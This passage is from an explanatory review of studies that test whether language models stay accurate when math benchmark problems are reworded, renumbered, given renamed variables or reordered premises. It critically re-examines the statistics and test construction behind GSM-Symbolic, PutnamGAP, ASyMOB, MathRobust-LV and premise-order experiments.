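Having the answer to every question allowed them to use a mixed model. A language model that cannot solve one version of a problem will probably fail many of the other 50, so 5,000 variants carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated questions. If p is the probability of a correct answer to a version of template t, the mixed model is

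log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u(t),

where "variant" is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original. The term u(t) is the random intercept, which raises or lowers the odds of success for every version of template t. The coefficient β₁ then measures how much harder the altered versions are than the original of the same problem. To find out how uncertain this estimate was, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and fitted the model again. They did this 2,000 times for each language model.

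Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop when tested individually. With 20 tests at the 5% level, however, about one would come out significant by chance even if nothing had changed. The researchers therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. After this correction, only Microsoft's phi-2 still had a significant drop.

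| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-trained | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-7B | 48.0% | 47.7% | 0.954 | 1.000 |

For phi-2, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.23 times the odds on the original. If phi-2 had a 50% chance of solving the original problem, its chance of solving a variant would be 0.23/1.23, or about 19%.

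These results do not show that the other 19 models were consistent, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of five or even seven points. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Eight results were significant, when only one would be expected by chance. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than a typical version, every model would appear to get worse.

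### Larger numbers

The original problems were probably easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they kept the numbers close to the original range, but the one template they illustrate in detail does not fit this description. The original problem has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals and 9 are stacking rings, leaving 14 bouncy balls. In the template, the total is between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls is between 85 and 200, so the template cannot produce the original problem.

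The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates how the template's numbers affect accuracy, based on how well two models add numbers of different lengths. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. For the instruction-trained Llama3-8B, the difference is under one percentage point. The estimate covers only one of 100 templates, but if the others were similar, a 4.5-point difference would account for most of Phi-3.5-mini's reported drop.

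Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the altered problems were larger overall than those in the originals. They compared the two sets of numbers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 12 percentage points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and judged it unlikely to account for the large drops on longer problems. They checked the equations in the instruction-trained Gemma2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. That difference is small, but it builds up over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, assuming independent errors. Arithmetic errors could plausibly explain a drop of about two percentage points for this model, but not the drop from 79.1% to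 41.8% on problems with two added clauses.

To separate the size of the numbers from other effects of the changes, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load, γ, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. If the pen problem used digits, its load would be log 3 + log 4 + log 5 ≈ 1.8. With 30, 40 and 50 it would be about 4.8, since each extra digit adds one. They then added γ to the mixed model:

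log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + β₂ × γ + u(t).

β₁ now measures the effect of being a variant among problems with the same number load. Four of the eight models with individually significant drops still had one after this adjustment: phi-2, Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Mathstral-7B, which was trained for mathematics.

The researchers also looked for the causes by changing the solved examples at the start of the prompt. Some new examples were plain rewordings, and others had separate headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. Two further sets asked for a short Python program, so that a computer would do the arithmetic. The eight models responded in different ways:

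- Phi-2 lost 20 points on the variants with the original examples and 17 with the headings. With the two kinds of program, it gained 3.6 points and lost 2.2, neither of which was significant. Its main weakness therefore seems to be arithmetic.
- Gemma-2B lost ten points with the reworded examples but none with the headings. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, and that writing out the facts helps.
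- Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B had a significant drop only with the original examples. With those examples, larger numbers did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so the researchers suspect that they rely on patterns from training.
- Llama3-8B had trouble with the new formats themselves. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples and 16% with the headings, and it left many answers empty.

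Some of these diagnoses are weakly supported. Gemma2-9B lost 7.9 points with the original examples and 5.5 with the reworded ones. Only the first drop is significant, but the two figures are too close to show that the rewording made a difference. Długosz and colleagues present the causes as hypotheses that would need evidence from inside the models. They tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, none newer than those in the original experiment.

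### Wrong sums and wrong plans

Adjusting for the size of the numbers makes sense if large numbers cause only arithmetic errors. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) tests whether large numbers also make models choose the wrong steps. Its tool, GSM-Ranges, replaces the one- and two-digit numbers in 100 GSM8K problems at six levels. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the one it replaces. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level multiplies both limits by ten, so level 6 uses numbers from 1 million to 10 million. When a solution multiplies two quantities, GSM-Ranges enlarges only one of them to keep the answers manageable.

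In one original problem, a teacher gives five dance classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Her weekly income is (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425. In the level 6 version, she gives 3,124,213 classes each weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday. The solution steps are the same, although the class counts are no longer realistic.

Nine models each answered 5,000 questions per level. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4o translated the model's reasoning into a Python program. If running the program gave the right answer, the plan was sound and the error was in the arithmetic or in copying a number. Otherwise, the error counted as logical. On the pen problem with new numbers, a model that writes "6 × 7 = 44, and 44 − 8 = 36" has made an arithmetic error, because the program 6 × 7 − 8 gives the right answer, 34. A model that writes "6 + 7 − 8 = 5" has made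 a logical error, because running 6 + 7 − 8 still gives the wrong answer.

Shrestha and colleagues showed GPT-4o only the numbers from each problem, because the model tended to repair faulty reasoning when it could see the full text. In a manual check, 197 of 200 classifications were correct.

Logical errors became more common with larger numbers in every model except GPT-4o, where the difference between levels 1 and 6 was close to zero. Over the same range, the share of answers with a logical error rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma2-2B, by 10 for WizardMath-7B, and by about 4 for Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the increase came by level 3, which fits the researchers' suggestion that numbers above some size are all about equally unfamiliar to a model.

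If large numbers also cause logical errors in small language models, then adjusting for number size in the mixed-model analysis removes some of the inconsistency that the test is meant to detect. Having a computer do the arithmetic separates arithmetic errors from logical errors more cleanly, because a program with the wrong plan still gives the wrong answer.

GSM-Ranges is also a better test for contamination, since level 1 changes the numbers without making them longer. Gemma2-2B made logical errors 6 percentage points more often at level 1 than on the original problems, and Mistral-7B 4 points more often. For Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o the difference was about 1 point, while Llama3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini made fewer logical errors on the changed problems. Some of the small models may therefore have memorised parts of GSM8K, but each comparison again depends on only 100 original problems.

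*GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) replaces numbers in GSM8K problems with equivalent but less obvious expressions, as one might write "√9 boxes" for "three boxes". The answer stays the same, so a model that had memorised it could still give it, and a drop in accuracy would more likely reflect difficulty with the notation. The new version is not strictly isomorphic to the original, because the solver has an extra calculation to do.

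Models trained for mathematics kept most of their accuracy, while general-purpose models lost a good deal. Negi and colleagues also gave the problems to people, who did about as well as models with around 7 billion parameters. Models with more than 70 billion parameters were more accurate and less affected by the changes. A model's accuracy can therefore drop on such problems even if it reasons the way people do.

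### Newer models and new stories

Models from 2025 lose little accuracy when only the names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model configurations, running each at least five times per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 1.3 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.9 points lower. The older Llama 3.1 lost 3.4 points, despite its 405 billion parameters.

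Singh and colleagues then had language models rewrite the stories while keeping the numbers, calculations and answer. In one example, a problem about the spread of a plague became one about a rumour. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | New names and numbers | New story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| o3 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
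| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Grok 3 | −0.8 | −3.7 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −3.4 | −6.8 | −9.7 |

The larger drops in the last two columns are hard to interpret because the researchers filtered the rewritten problems for difficulty. They first had three other models attempt each rewritten problem. If all three solved it, the researchers kept it only if its wording was neither too close to the original nor too far from it. They didn't apply this wording test to problems that only some of the three solved. They also didn't filter the originals this way, so the rewritten set would contain a larger share of hard problems even if new stories had no effect on the average model. With the strictest setting, which removed every problem that all three solved, the average relative drop reached about 28%.

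The filter probably does not explain everything. Mistakes in the answer key are an unlikely cause, since two people reviewed every rewritten problem and the researchers dropped those that failed review. But a fair comparison would use original problems selected in the same way. Until someone makes that comparison, the small drops in the first column are better evidence of how much these models depend on familiar names and numbers.

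### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in accuracy in the GSM-Symbolic experiment came from adding details that don't affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues called the set of altered problems GSM-NoOp, after "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

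GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on problems with new names and numbers to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to each problem. O1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found the drops statistically significant for all 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried putting eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause, in the prompt. Several models did no better, though some of the weaker ones improved a lot.

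Whether these are reasoning errors depends on whether the added clauses are irrelevant, and the published examples differ on this. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. Prices were 10% lower last year, and the problem is to find how much he should pay now. The answer is $291. O1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is clearly a mistake.

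In another problem, the question is how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. O1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. That is not the best reading, but "if" suggests that the donation matters, and people usually expect the details in a question to be relevant.

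Researchers who repeated the experiment in March 2026 tried to measure how much this ambiguity matters. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write new distracting clauses, which gave them 945 usable problems. On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. On those 117, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

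The result for GPT-4o is especially informative because that model lost more than 30 points in the original experiment. With 117 problems, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about four points. The rerun therefore cannot rule out a small effect, but it does rule out a drop nearly as large as the original one on these problems.

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The two models agreed only weakly (kappa 0.32), and much of the disagreement seems to come from GPT-5.5 being stricter. If the kappa refers to the decision to keep or discard a clause, Opus must also have kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. The drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever model did the filtering, so the result does not depend on the stricter standard.

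A more serious concern is that the judges were also language models. A clause that misleads one model into using it in a calculation may lead another to call it ambiguous, and the filter would then remove exactly the problems that the test needs. Some accepted clauses were easy to dismiss, such as a remark that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, but others were more misleading, such as a 15% discount that applied only to larger orders.

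The filter rejected a clause about the items having been on sale for €12 each last month. This clause closely resembles the remark about last year's prices in Liam's problem, which o1-preview got wrong even though the question was fairly clear. The filter may therefore have removed some genuine errors along with the ambiguous questions. People could settle this by judging the clauses without seeing any model's answers, but doing so for the original experiment would require Apple's problems.

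## Renamed variables in advanced mathematics

Renaming the people and objects in a school word problem has little effect on most models. Names matter more in advanced mathematics, where variables appear on almost every line of a solution and mathematicians choose their names by convention. A reader who sees r and h in a geometry problem expects a radius and a height. If a model relies on these conventions instead of the definitions in the problem, it should do worse when the names change.

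Hao and colleagues tested this with PutnamGAP, their collection of 1,051 Putnam problems. For each problem, they made four versions with renamed variables and one with a new setting.

### Four ways to rename a variable

A problem from 1938 concerns a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. The solver has to find the shape with the greatest volume V for a given surface area S. If the cylinder has radius r and height h, then V = πr²h + 2 × ⅓πr²h = (5/3)πr²h. These are the new names for the four variables:

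| Renaming | V | r | h | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude | surfacearea |
| Confusing | calendar | monument | daybreak | landscape |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depthvalue | corevolume |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | asdfghjk |

O3 received each variable's role and context and proposed a new name. A program rejected names already in use. Without it, r and h could both become "size", which would turn r²h into size³ and change the problem. Constants such as π kept their names. If each variable gets a unique new name, every equation and solution step has an exact counterpart, so the variant is strictly isomorphic to the original.

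The substitution can still replace ordinary words by mistake. For a problem from 1989, the variable a became "coefalpha". When Hao and colleagues applied this change to a model's solution, it also replaced the English article "a", producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point". The reference solutions come from the same kind of substitution, so they may contain similar errors.

The buoy problem has a different flaw. Its question names no variables, leaving the solver to choose them, so the four renamed questions are identical to the original and only the reference solution changes. Hao and colleagues do not report how many problems are like this, but each one dilutes the measured effect of renaming.

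In the version with a new setting, the buoy has one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and its flat bottom counts towards the surface area. The solver can follow the same plan: write down the area and volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate and check the endpoints. But the best ratio h/r changes from 2√5/5 (about 0.89) to the root of a cubic equation (about 1.55). The calculations no longer correspond one to one, so these rewrites are not strictly isomorphic.

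### Results for 18 models

The table gives accuracy on the original problems in percent, followed by the change in percentage points for each kind of variant.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Confusing | Misleading | Garbled | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.9 | −14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5 | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
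| o4-mini | 41.5 | +1.5 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9 | −1.5 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.6 |
| Average of all 18 | 28.3 | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

The abstract of the paper's 2025 version gives o3's loss from renaming as 4.7 points. That figure is for garbled names, which lowered o3's score the most of the four kinds of renaming and were the only kind with a significant effect on it at the 5% level. Descriptive names slightly raised its score. But all 18 models lost accuracy with misleading names and with garbled names.

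The much larger drops in the last column are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because many of the rewrites are harder than the originals. Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the difficulty of the two problems in each pair without being told which was the original. It rated 487 rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 equally hard. On the 537 equal pairs, the average drop was only 3.4 points, while the most harmful renaming lowered scores by 2.0 points on the same problems.

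Some rewrites are also faulty. Hao and colleagues print four that o3 failed after solving the original. One of the originals defines three series:

u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …

v = x + x⁴/4! + x⁷/7! + …

w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + x⁸/8! + …

One original problem asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and asks for a proof that the expression equals 8. That holds at x = 0, but the expression is about 8.008 at x = 1, so no valid proof exists. Another rewrite asks for the length of "the segment" between two points on a curve. The intended answer was the length along the curve, but o3 calculated the straight-line distance and lost the mark. Both rewrites had passed o3's checks, which suggests that the checks were less reliable than the paper's calculations imply.

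### A robustness score and its weakness

Hao and colleagues count right-to-wrong changes only among the problems that a model solved in their original form. If they scored robustness as the share of all problems without such a change, GPT-4o-mini could not fall below 0.957, because it solved only 4.3% of the originals. Their capability-loss rate is

L = b / (b + s),

where b is the number of problems solved in the original but missed in the variant, and s is the number solved in both.

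This score can overstate a model's fragility because it includes only problems the model solved once, and some of those successes were lucky. If a model solves each problem with probability p regardless of the variable names, the expected loss rate is roughly the average of p(1 − p) over all problems divided by the average of p. A model with a 70% chance on every problem would fail 30% of its solved problems on a second attempt, even if the text never changed.

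With descriptive names, the loss rate over all 18 models was also 30%, although average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Out of every 100 attempts, about 28 were correct on the original problem. With descriptive names, between eight and nine of those became wrong, but nearly eight others became correct. With garbled names, about ten became wrong and seven became correct.

Much of this movement in both directions probably occurs because models can answer differently when rerun on the same problem. Hao and colleagues ran each renamed problem only once in the main experiment, so we cannot tell how much. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times, but only on originals and new-setting rewrites. In another experiment, four models retried renamed problems that they had missed but whose originals they had solved. With no extra help, they solved 23% to 27%, depending on the kind of renaming.

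Chance does not explain why garbled names lowered average accuracy, since random variation should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it. Hao and colleagues also found a drop on ALG514, a set of algebra word problems much easier than Putnam problems. With garbled names, one model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.3%, as 35 answers changed from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right (McNemar's test, p = 0.002).

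### Graders, longer names and very short answers

Some of the lost accuracy could come from the grading. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference solution that also used the new names. For the buoy problem, it might have had to compare a solution written in r and h with one written in "monument" and "daybreak". Graders from three companies agreed on at least 49 of 50 solutions, but they could all have the same difficulty with strange names. Translating the solutions back into the original names before grading would remove this concern.

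The grader probably does not explain the whole drop. On calculation problems, where the grade depends mainly on the final answer, the loss rate still rose from 21.3% with descriptive names to 25.6% with garbled ones.

Longer text doesn't fully explain the drop in performance either. All the new names are longer than single letters, but descriptive names hurt performance only slightly. This comparison is imperfect because a random string usually takes more tokens than an English word of the same length.

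Hao and colleagues counted failed answers that contained hardly any reasoning, defined as those with fewer than 200 characters or less than a quarter of the length of the model's correct solution to the original problem. These made up 63% of Claude Opus 4's failures when variables had misleading names, compared with 2% when they had descriptive names. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model gave up, although a refusal or an interrupted reply would also produce a short answer. For o3, such answers made up at most 6% of failures with any kind of renaming.

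Misleading names would probably slow people down too. Someone who reads "surfacearea" where the problem means volume has to keep correcting the natural interpretation, at least until they write V instead. Hao and colleagues did not test people, but they told o3 to change garbled names back into clear symbols. Its accuracy on 100 problems rose from 48% to 58% (p = 0.077). With a longer prompt that also required a written summary of the renaming, accuracy was only 53%. If the first gain is real, some of o3's errors came from keeping track of the names, and it could solve those problems after simplifying the names.

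### Memorised notation

Putnam problems and their solutions have been in print for decades. A model trained on a solution may reproduce it more easily when the problem keeps its original variable names. Renaming the variables would then lower the model's score by making the text less familiar, even if the model never understood the solution.

This explanation predicts that descriptive names should hurt performance about as much as garbled ones, because both replace the original letters. For most models, descriptive names hurt performance much less. The results fit better with the idea that names carry useful information about what each variable means. "Radius" preserves this information, "qzxwvtnp" removes it and "perimeterlength" gives the wrong information. A model can learn what names usually mean without memorising a particular solution.

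Hao and colleagues also compared the 518 problems that appear in an earlier public collection, *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), with the 533 that don't. *Putnam-AXIOM* has its own variants of 100 problems, 63 of which change only variable names. Renaming lowered scores by an average of 2.7 points on the 518 problems and 1.8 on the others. The larger drop on the 518 seems at first to support memorisation, since models are more likely to have seen those problems.

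But new settings also reduced accuracy more on the 518 problems, by 12.1 points compared with 7.7 on the others. Both drops are about one and a half times as large as on the other problems. The same pattern would appear if the 518 problems were easier, because the models would have more correct answers to lose. Comparing the two groups' original accuracies would help distinguish these explanations.

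### New symbols in university mathematics

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) checks answers with a computer algebra program instead of a language model. The program tests whether the difference between the tested model's answer and the reference answer simplifies to zero, and also compares the two numerically, so it accepts equivalent answers such as ½√x and √x/2.

More than 35,000 variants were made from 100 university-level problems. Some insert new symbols, so that ∫x²eˣdx becomes ∫x²e^(Fx)dx. The solution method is similar, but it needs an extra substitution and the answer contains F. Others multiply parts of the problem by complicated expressions equal to 1, such as sin²(Ax) + cos²(Ax), which adds work but leaves the answer unchanged. Neither kind is strictly isomorphic to the original problem. The table gives accuracy in percent for models working without code.

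| Model | Original | New symbols | Expressions equal to 1 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 26.9 | 3.8 | 11.8 |

Shalyt and colleagues' conclusion that the three strongest models are far more robust than the others holds for expressions equal to 1, but not for new symbols alone. With expressions equal to 1, the strongest models kept more than 80% of their original accuracy, while GPT-4.1 kept about half. With new symbols alone, they lost 15 to 23 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 14. The overall scores obscure this difference because more than half of the variants contain expressions equal to 1.

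Length cannot explain all of the losses. Replacing every new symbol with the number 1 leaves the mathematics unchanged and adds only a few characters, yet some models lost at least half their accuracy. Shalyt and colleagues also tested contamination by putting the original problem and its answer in the prompt. On the harder variants, this raised the accuracy of three models by only 2 to 7 points. Knowing the original therefore helps little with those variants, but it could still raise a model's score on the originals, which would make the drop look larger.

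### New variables and new stories

*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on 130 high-school competition problems and 520 rewrites. Each rewrite changes the variable names, story and phrasing together, so the results do not isolate the effect of renaming.

Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models. The two largest drops, 11.5 and 9.6 points, were both for models with about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, which is equivalent to one of the 130 original problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. Half of the problems came from the widely used MATH dataset and half from other past competitions. The average drop was 1.5 points on the MATH problems and 3.5 on the others. We would expect the opposite if memorising MATH were the main cause of the drops.

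At least one rewrite changes the problem. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio between them would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. The equation is

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x),

which gives x = 5. In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired 4y more first editions or if he gave her y signed copies. But receiving signed copies does not increase her number of first editions. The natural equation is

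(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y),

which gives y = 8, while the answer key says 5.

Kirtane and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand, so this error may be unusual. They decided to change everything at once after a pilot on a single example, in which strong models were least accurate on rewrites of that kind. If the pilot used the example with this error, the models may have scored badly because they read the rewrite correctly.

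### Stronger and newer models

In PutnamGAP, stronger models lose a smaller share of their accuracy when variables are renamed. With garbled names, GPT-4o loses about 28% of its original accuracy, Claude Opus 4 19%, o3 9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%. The loss in percentage points does not shrink in the same way, because stronger models have more correct answers to lose. MathRobust-LV suggests that on easier problems, where the strongest models already score close to 100%, changing both the names and the story makes almost no difference to their accuracy.

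Models still treated equivalent statements inconsistently in 2026. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) tested models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They argue that a model should have the same probability of proving equivalent statements, a standard that allows for variation between reruns. The models fell well short of this standard, and in some cases a model that nearly always proved a theorem almost never proved an equivalent version. Lean checks the proofs, so grading errors cannot explain the difference. However, the changes included reordered arguments and rearranged algebra, so the results do not isolate the effect of renaming. Nor does an example in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), where GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20% on one problem after experts edited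 it to exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions.

Hao and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 100 Putnam problems, though some calls failed, leaving 85 to 87 usable pairs per renaming. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points with descriptive names, 4.7 with confusing names, 8.0 with misleading names and 11.8 with garbled names. Only the last drop was significant (p = 0.021), and it would not be after correcting for testing four renamings. With garbled names, 13 answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The loss is about 20% of the original accuracy, more than twice o3's relative loss, but with so few changed answers the true figure could be much smaller.

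## Reordered premises and scrambled text

Unlike renaming, reordering keeps a problem's words and changes only their order. If every sentence still means the same in its new position, the new version is strictly isomorphic to the original. For example, "if A, then B", "if B, then C" and "A is true" together imply that C is true, in whatever order they appear.

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models reach the same conclusion when a problem's premises are reordered. They generated puzzles from nonsense words, with facts such as "Alice is fum", rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and a conclusion to prove. The proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 puzzles for each length. Each puzzle appeared in five orders and with zero, five or ten distracting rules that the proof did not use. The conclusion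 always followed from the premises, so a model could answer "true" without reasoning correctly. The researchers therefore gave credit only when every step of the proof was valid.

### Measuring order against the proof

Suppose A is true, the question is whether E is true, and there are four rules:

1. If A, then B.
2. If B, then C.
3. If C, then D.
4. If D, then E.

The proof uses the rules in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, which is the forward order. Kendall's tau measures how closely another order matches it by looking at every pair of rules:

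τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Four rules make six pairs. The forward order has τ = 1 and the backward order has τ = −1. The order 2, 4, 1, 3 keeps three pairs in proof order and reverses the other three, so τ = 0.

How hard an order is depends on the solver's method. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies any rule whose condition holds. Backward chaining starts from the conclusion, looks for a rule that would establish it, and then tries to establish that rule's condition. Suppose a solver reads from top to bottom, uses each rule as soon as it can, and returns to the top if it has not finished. It then needs this many readings:

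| Order | τ | Forward chaining | Backward chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The mixed order requires rereading under either method.

### Accuracy in different orders

The table gives accuracy in percent on proofs with 12 rules and no distracting rules.

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
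| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best in the forward order, and PaLM 2-L lost more than 30 points when the order was reversed. The two weakest models could hardly solve puzzles this long, but they showed the same pattern on shorter ones. With seven rules, Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 65.5% in the forward order to an average of 22.5% in the three mixed orders. But GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in every order when the proof needed only four rules.

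PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order of the rules moved further from their order in the proof, but GPT-4-turbo did not. With five distracting rules, GPT-4-turbo solved 72.5% of the 12-rule puzzles in backward order and 49.5% to 61.5% in the mixed orders. We would expect this if it sometimes worked back from the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues say that distracting rules magnify the effect of order, but this is only partly true in percentage points. On the 12-rule puzzles, switching from the forward order to the mixed ones lowered GPT-4-turbo's score by 15.7 points with no distracting rules, 23.3 with five and 17.5 with ten. Distracting rules also lowered its forward-order score, to 57.5% with ten of them. As a share of the forward-order score, the loss rose from 16% to 29% and then 30%. For PaLM 2-L, it rose from 24% to 40% and then 50%.

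Models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, which could have explained these results. To check, the researchers put the relevant rules at the beginning, middle or end of PaLM 2-L's prompt without changing their order. On eight-rule puzzles with ten distracting rules, accuracy stayed at 67% to 68% in the forward order and 39% to 40% in the backward order. The prompts were also short, at no more than 300 tokens.

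### Reading from left to right

When a language model processes a token of its prompt, it can use only the tokens before it. In the forward order, by the time the model reaches "if B, then C", it has already processed everything that shows B to be true. In the backward order, it starts with "if D, then E" and has processed nothing about how to reach D. Once it begins to write, it can use the whole prompt and apply the rules in any order, but it has to pick the right one at each step. If its training text mostly presents steps in the order they are used, it may just apply the next rule in the prompt. Chen and colleagues mention both the models' design and their training as possible causes, without choosing between them.

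The errors suggest that models tend to apply rules in the order they are listed. When the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented the missing fact and applied the rule anyway. On the 12-rule puzzles, invented facts made 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs wrong in the forward order and 30% in the backward order. For GPT-4-turbo the figures were 1.5% and 12.5%.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the habit of working from the top down helps. GPT-4o worked through statements from Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan this way and got the wrong answer. When Dan's statement came first and Alice's last, it used the same approach and got the right answer. Across the whole test, shuffling raised GPT-4o's score and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o's gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, though, because shuffling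 also made it answer "yes" less often, and most of the correct answers were "no".

When premises are reordered, models may struggle mainly with working out what to do next, rather than with reading the disordered text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning traces, and models could still extract the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. Those traces already contained the results of their steps, which a model solving a shuffled puzzle has to find for itself.

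A model can answer consistently and still represent the order of the premises internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models chains of functions, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in 50 orders. More accurate models tended to keep the orders further apart in their internal representations, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 across three versions of the task. The weakest correlation was no longer significant after adjusting for model size, and none of the correlations establishes that representing the order helps.

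### Order effects in people

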